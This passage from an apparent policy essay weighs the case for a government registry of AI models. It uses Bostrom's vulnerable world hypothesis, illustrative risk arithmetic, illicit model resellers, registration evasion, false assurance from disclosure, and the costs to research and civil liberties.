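Enforcement prevents less fraud if the fraudsters switch to other tools instead of giving up. Suppose the 600 could still steal $16,000 a year each with a registered model or an old-fashioned phishing kit. Enforcement would then prevent only $4,000 of fraud per person, or $2.4 million in total, which is less than it cost. A government therefore needs to know how much an unregistered model adds to what criminals could do anyway. The criminal chatbots on sale in 2023 probably added very little, since most of them ran on models that any customer could use.

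### Disasters that happen once

Deterring ordinary offenders may do nothing to prevent a rare disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would leave it alone, but among billions of people a few would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

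His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade. He regards this as an open question. His main examples of technologies that individuals could misuse are nuclear and biological weapons, not AI models.

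Bostrom argues that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. If he is right, punishment cannot be the main protection against it.

Reducing the number of dangerous people would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet.

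Suppose, for illustration, that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any of seven ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 10 million. If 10,000 people would attack, they would be enough in four of the seven ranges, so the chance of devastation would be 57 per cent. Halving their number to 5,000 would reduce the chance only to 53 per cent. In the earlier example with evenly spread risk, by contrast, halving the number of users from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance of disaster from 63 to 39 per cent.

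Guha and colleagues doubt that AI models belong in this category. They recall that in 2010 a breakthrough in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and warnings that amateurs would build new viruses at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, but Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. That comparison is now weak evidence because current models are far more capable than the ones the students used.

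A separate point about biological weapons has held up better. Making such weapons requires physical materials as well as advice, and Guha and colleagues suggest that restricting those materials may be more fruitful than regulating language models. Harris, who is much more worried about AI, also wants suppliers of custom DNA to take precautions. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These controls would work whichever model the attacker had used, registered or not.

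Enforcement can also help by delaying access. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first require specialised equipment, so for several years only a small group could misuse them. Screening that group could make a meaningful difference while others prepare defences. Frontier models go through a similar stage when only the developer has the weights.

Suppose dangerous users' access to a model creates a 20 per cent chance of disaster each year until a defence, such as a vaccine, is ready in five years. The total risk is then 67 per cent. Delaying their access by one year reduces it to 59 per cent, and delaying it by two years reduces it to 49 per cent. Open models probably trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so suspending one closed model would be unlikely to delay access by two years.

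Bostrom's own solution is far more intrusive than a registry. He illustrates it with a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send recordings to computers. If the computers detect suspicious activity, an officer watches the recording and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom says very little about the dangers of such a system, but he warns readers not to infer that he thinks the arguments against it are weak.

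Few people would accept that level of surveillance without strong evidence that the danger was real. Hadfield points out that leading AI scientists disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are ridiculous. She sees a registry partly as a way for governments to collect evidence that would help settle the question. That is a good reason to have a registry, but the registry would not stop Bostrom's attacker.

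### The price and quality of illicit models

Smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers up to twice the manufacturer's price, but illicit access to AI models is usually cheaper than official access. The claim that exclusion makes illicit supply more expensive is therefore false for models so far, though the claim that it lowers quality is correct, since some sellers secretly substitute a weaker model.

Resellers can undercut the developer because they did not train the model and often pay little or nothing for access. A company that developed and sold its own unregistered model would have to pay for its computing. If the service cost $5 million a year to run, 10,000 customers would each have to pay $500 a year. If all but 100 left, the price would rise to $50,000. The seller could cut some costs as customers left, but not the cost of training the next model.

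This gives enforcement an indirect way to affect dangerous users. In the earlier example, deterring only harmless customers left the chance of disaster at 65 per cent, but that assumed the ten dangerous users could still get the model. If they depended on a commercial seller that closed after losing its other customers, they would lose access. This fails when the weights are free to download, because the supply no longer depends on anyone making money.

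The activity may also move abroad. Harris sees a significant risk that developers will evade national rules unless governments cooperate, first in pairs and eventually through a treaty or an international agency. Hadfield's verification duty should work well against a foreign company that wants American business customers, but it does nothing about one that sells only elsewhere, even if Americans can download its model.

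Suspending hosted models too freely would make the problem worse, because each suspension would give foreign customers another reason to choose models that an American registry cannot reach. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed other countries that the American government could withdraw a hosted model without notice. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Some governments already treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure.

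That insurance may not last either. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In the meantime, developers and customers would have less reason to leave a registry that required little and suspended models only rarely and after a clear legal process. But such a registry would also prevent less harm, since much of a registry's protective effect comes from its power to suspend models.

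### What evasion reveals

Hadfield and colleagues expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest. How well it does so depends on how many harmless people also fail to register.

Suppose 1,000 companies have to register, and 20 of them have bad intentions. Fifteen of the 20 stay off the register. If 10 per cent of the 980 harmless companies also fail to register, through ignorance or neglect, 113 companies are missing, and only 13 per cent of those have bad intentions. If just 1 per cent of the harmless companies fail to register, about 25 are missing, and 60 per cent of those have bad intentions. Failing to register is therefore much stronger evidence of bad intentions when almost all harmless companies register. This is an argument for making registration easy and for sending reminders and small fines to careless companies, even though those companies pose no danger.

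Making registration easy also weakens the test, because a dishonest developer can fill in a short form as easily as an honest one. In the example, five companies with bad intentions registered anyway. If the form required only an address and the owners' names, all 20 might register. Companies with bad intentions have more reason to stay away if they must describe a model's capabilities and can be punished for false answers. But honest companies also need longer to answer those questions, and more of them may register late.

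Many evaders would be harmless even under a well-designed law. The shadow sellers described in *Real Money, Fake Models* rarely disclose a business registration, yet their customers include ordinary academics. Some open-source developers might refuse to register on principle. Investigators should therefore treat a missing registration as a reason to ask questions rather than as evidence of a plot.

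Enforcement can help investigators by reducing the number of people they have to consider. Suppose they can examine 50 illicit users a year. If there are 1,000 users, ten of them dangerous, investigators will on average examine one dangerous person every two years. If enforcement has already deterred 900 harmless users, they will examine about five a year. Stopping those five before they act would reduce the chance of disaster from 65 to 41 per cent. This assumes that investigators can find the remaining users, which is unlikely for people who run downloaded weights at home.

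Prosecutors might also find a registration offence useful when they cannot prove a more serious crime. In 1931, for example, a jury convicted Al Capone of tax evasion after the authorities had failed for years to convict him of violent crimes. Similarly, a prosecutor who suspected a seller of helping fraudsters could charge the seller with offering an unregistered model. The missing registration would be easy to prove, although the model's training compute and the seller's knowledge might not be.

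Such charges have drawbacks that prosecutors may overlook. The legal scholars Daniel Richman and William Stuntz argued in *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005) that charging people with lesser crimes than the ones they are suspected of makes law enforcement less transparent and probably weakens deterrence. If a seller who helped plan an attack went to prison for a paperwork offence, other sellers might conclude only that they should file the paperwork. A broad offence would also let officials choose whom to prosecute among many technical offenders, and some might use that power against their critics.

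### False assurance

A list of registered models may lead people to trust the models on it too much. Guha and colleagues warn that incomplete or incorrect disclosures can give false assurance. They cite U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of a public inventory of its AI. Anyone who relied on the inventory would have underestimated the agency's use of AI, and discovering such an omission can damage trust in the rest of the list.

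Disclosure can also change how people behave. Guha and colleagues cite research by George Loewenstein and others on advisers who had to disclose their conflicts of interest. After disclosing them, the advisers felt comfortable giving more biased advice, while their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it because doing so would signal distrust. A software company might similarly use its registration number to reassure customers, who might then ask fewer questions about safety.

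Confidential registration is especially easy to misunderstand in this way, because the public would see that a model was registered but not what its developer had disclosed. The official logo in the 2024 registry plan would add to the confusion if buyers took it for a safety certificate.

The FDA's rules for medical device makers offer a partial solution. They treat as misleading any suggestion that registration amounts to official approval. An AI registry could adopt the same rule and put a plain warning beside every entry. Officials would also need to heed the warning, because a nearly complete list of honest companies could make them underestimate what is missing from it.

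### Effects on people who already obey the law

Supporters of a registration law could also argue that it changes what people consider normal and responsible, so they comply even when nobody is likely to catch them. An engineer might refuse to work on an undeclared model, or a purchasing manager might routinely ask for a registration number.

The most relevant evidence is a study by Colleen Honigsberg, one of Guha's co-authors, which found that hedge funds misreported their returns less after they had to register. The funds also improved their internal governance, for example by hiring or changing auditors. This suggests that a duty to report can improve a company's habits. But managers may have feared that regulators or auditors would notice misreporting, so the study does not show that they came to think it was wrong.

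Better evidence of a change in norms comes from Switzerland, where some cantons used to fine people who did not vote. The economist Patricia Funk found in a 2007 study that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished compulsory voting, even though the fines had been only symbolic. Hardly anyone can have voted just to avoid such a small fine, so the law itself seems to have influenced people. However, voting was already a familiar civic duty, unlike registering an AI model.

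A fine can also weaken a sense of obligation, as it did for the Israeli parents who came to see a late fee as the price of a service. Many New York gun owners ignored a registration law that they and some of their sheriffs considered illegitimate. Large AI companies would probably adopt registration as a professional norm, because they already employ compliance staff and several of their leaders have called for regulation. But developers who believe that powerful AI should be free to everyone might take pride in refusing to register.

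Norms would probably most affect people who already comply, and would influence dangerous users indirectly. An employee who sees registration as a basic duty is more likely to report a colleague who evades it, and a cloud company with the same attitude is more likely to question an anonymous customer.

### Costs to research and liberty

A government has to weigh these benefits against the cost of running the registry and the burden on everyone who must use it. If the whole system cost $100 million a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the registry would pay for itself by reducing the annual chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The same calculation makes almost any safety measure look worthwhile, including Bostrom's freedom tags, so it is useful only with some evidence that the measure reduces the risk. It also leaves out harms that are hard to express in money, such as the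 loss of privacy.

Registration could defeat its own purpose if it slowed down academics and open-source developers. Guha and colleagues point out that much of what governments know about large models comes from these groups. Officials might then end up knowing less. Guha and colleagues also expect small organisations to find the paperwork harder than large ones, as small federal agencies did when they had to list their uses of AI.

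The size of this burden depends mainly on the threshold. Very few academic projects approach 10^26 operations. Harris would also count a model as higher risk if it cost more than $100,000 to train or had more than 10 billion parameters, which would cover many university and hobbyist models. A government that kept lowering its threshold to catch cheap, capable models would also cover more of these projects, so closing one route for evasion would increase the burden on open research.

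Some of this burden is avoidable. American securities law imposes lighter requirements on smaller companies, and an AI registry could do the same. Harris suggests that governments build public computing facilities so that researchers can use powerful models without depending on a few companies. These would help academics who need access, but not those who need to publish weights so that others can examine and modify them.

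Governments could instead punish harmful uses and leave the models alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the argument that this approach leaves developers free to experiment without burdensome licences and technical standards. Hadfield and colleagues themselves accept that existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling things people could do with these models. That may be enough for fraud, but a law that applies only after the harm has little value against a disaster that nobody can reverse. Registration at least gives officials a chance to act sooner.

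The threat to civil liberties depends on whom the law covers. A duty on large developers and commercial sellers hardly affects anyone's private life. Enforcing a ban on private possession would mean searching people's homes and computers, usually for a file that nobody has used to cause harm. The searches would mostly affect harmless users, while the most dangerous ones took care to hide.

Even a duty on business buyers could create a record of which models each company used and when. This would happen if the company's software contacted the registry each time it used a model. Web browsers had a similar problem when they checked with the issuers of security certificates that a certificate was still valid, because each check revealed to the issuer which site the person was visiting. A registry could avoid this by regularly publishing a list of suspended models that buyers' software downloads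 and checks locally. The software would detect suspensions slightly later, but the registry could not see who was using which model.
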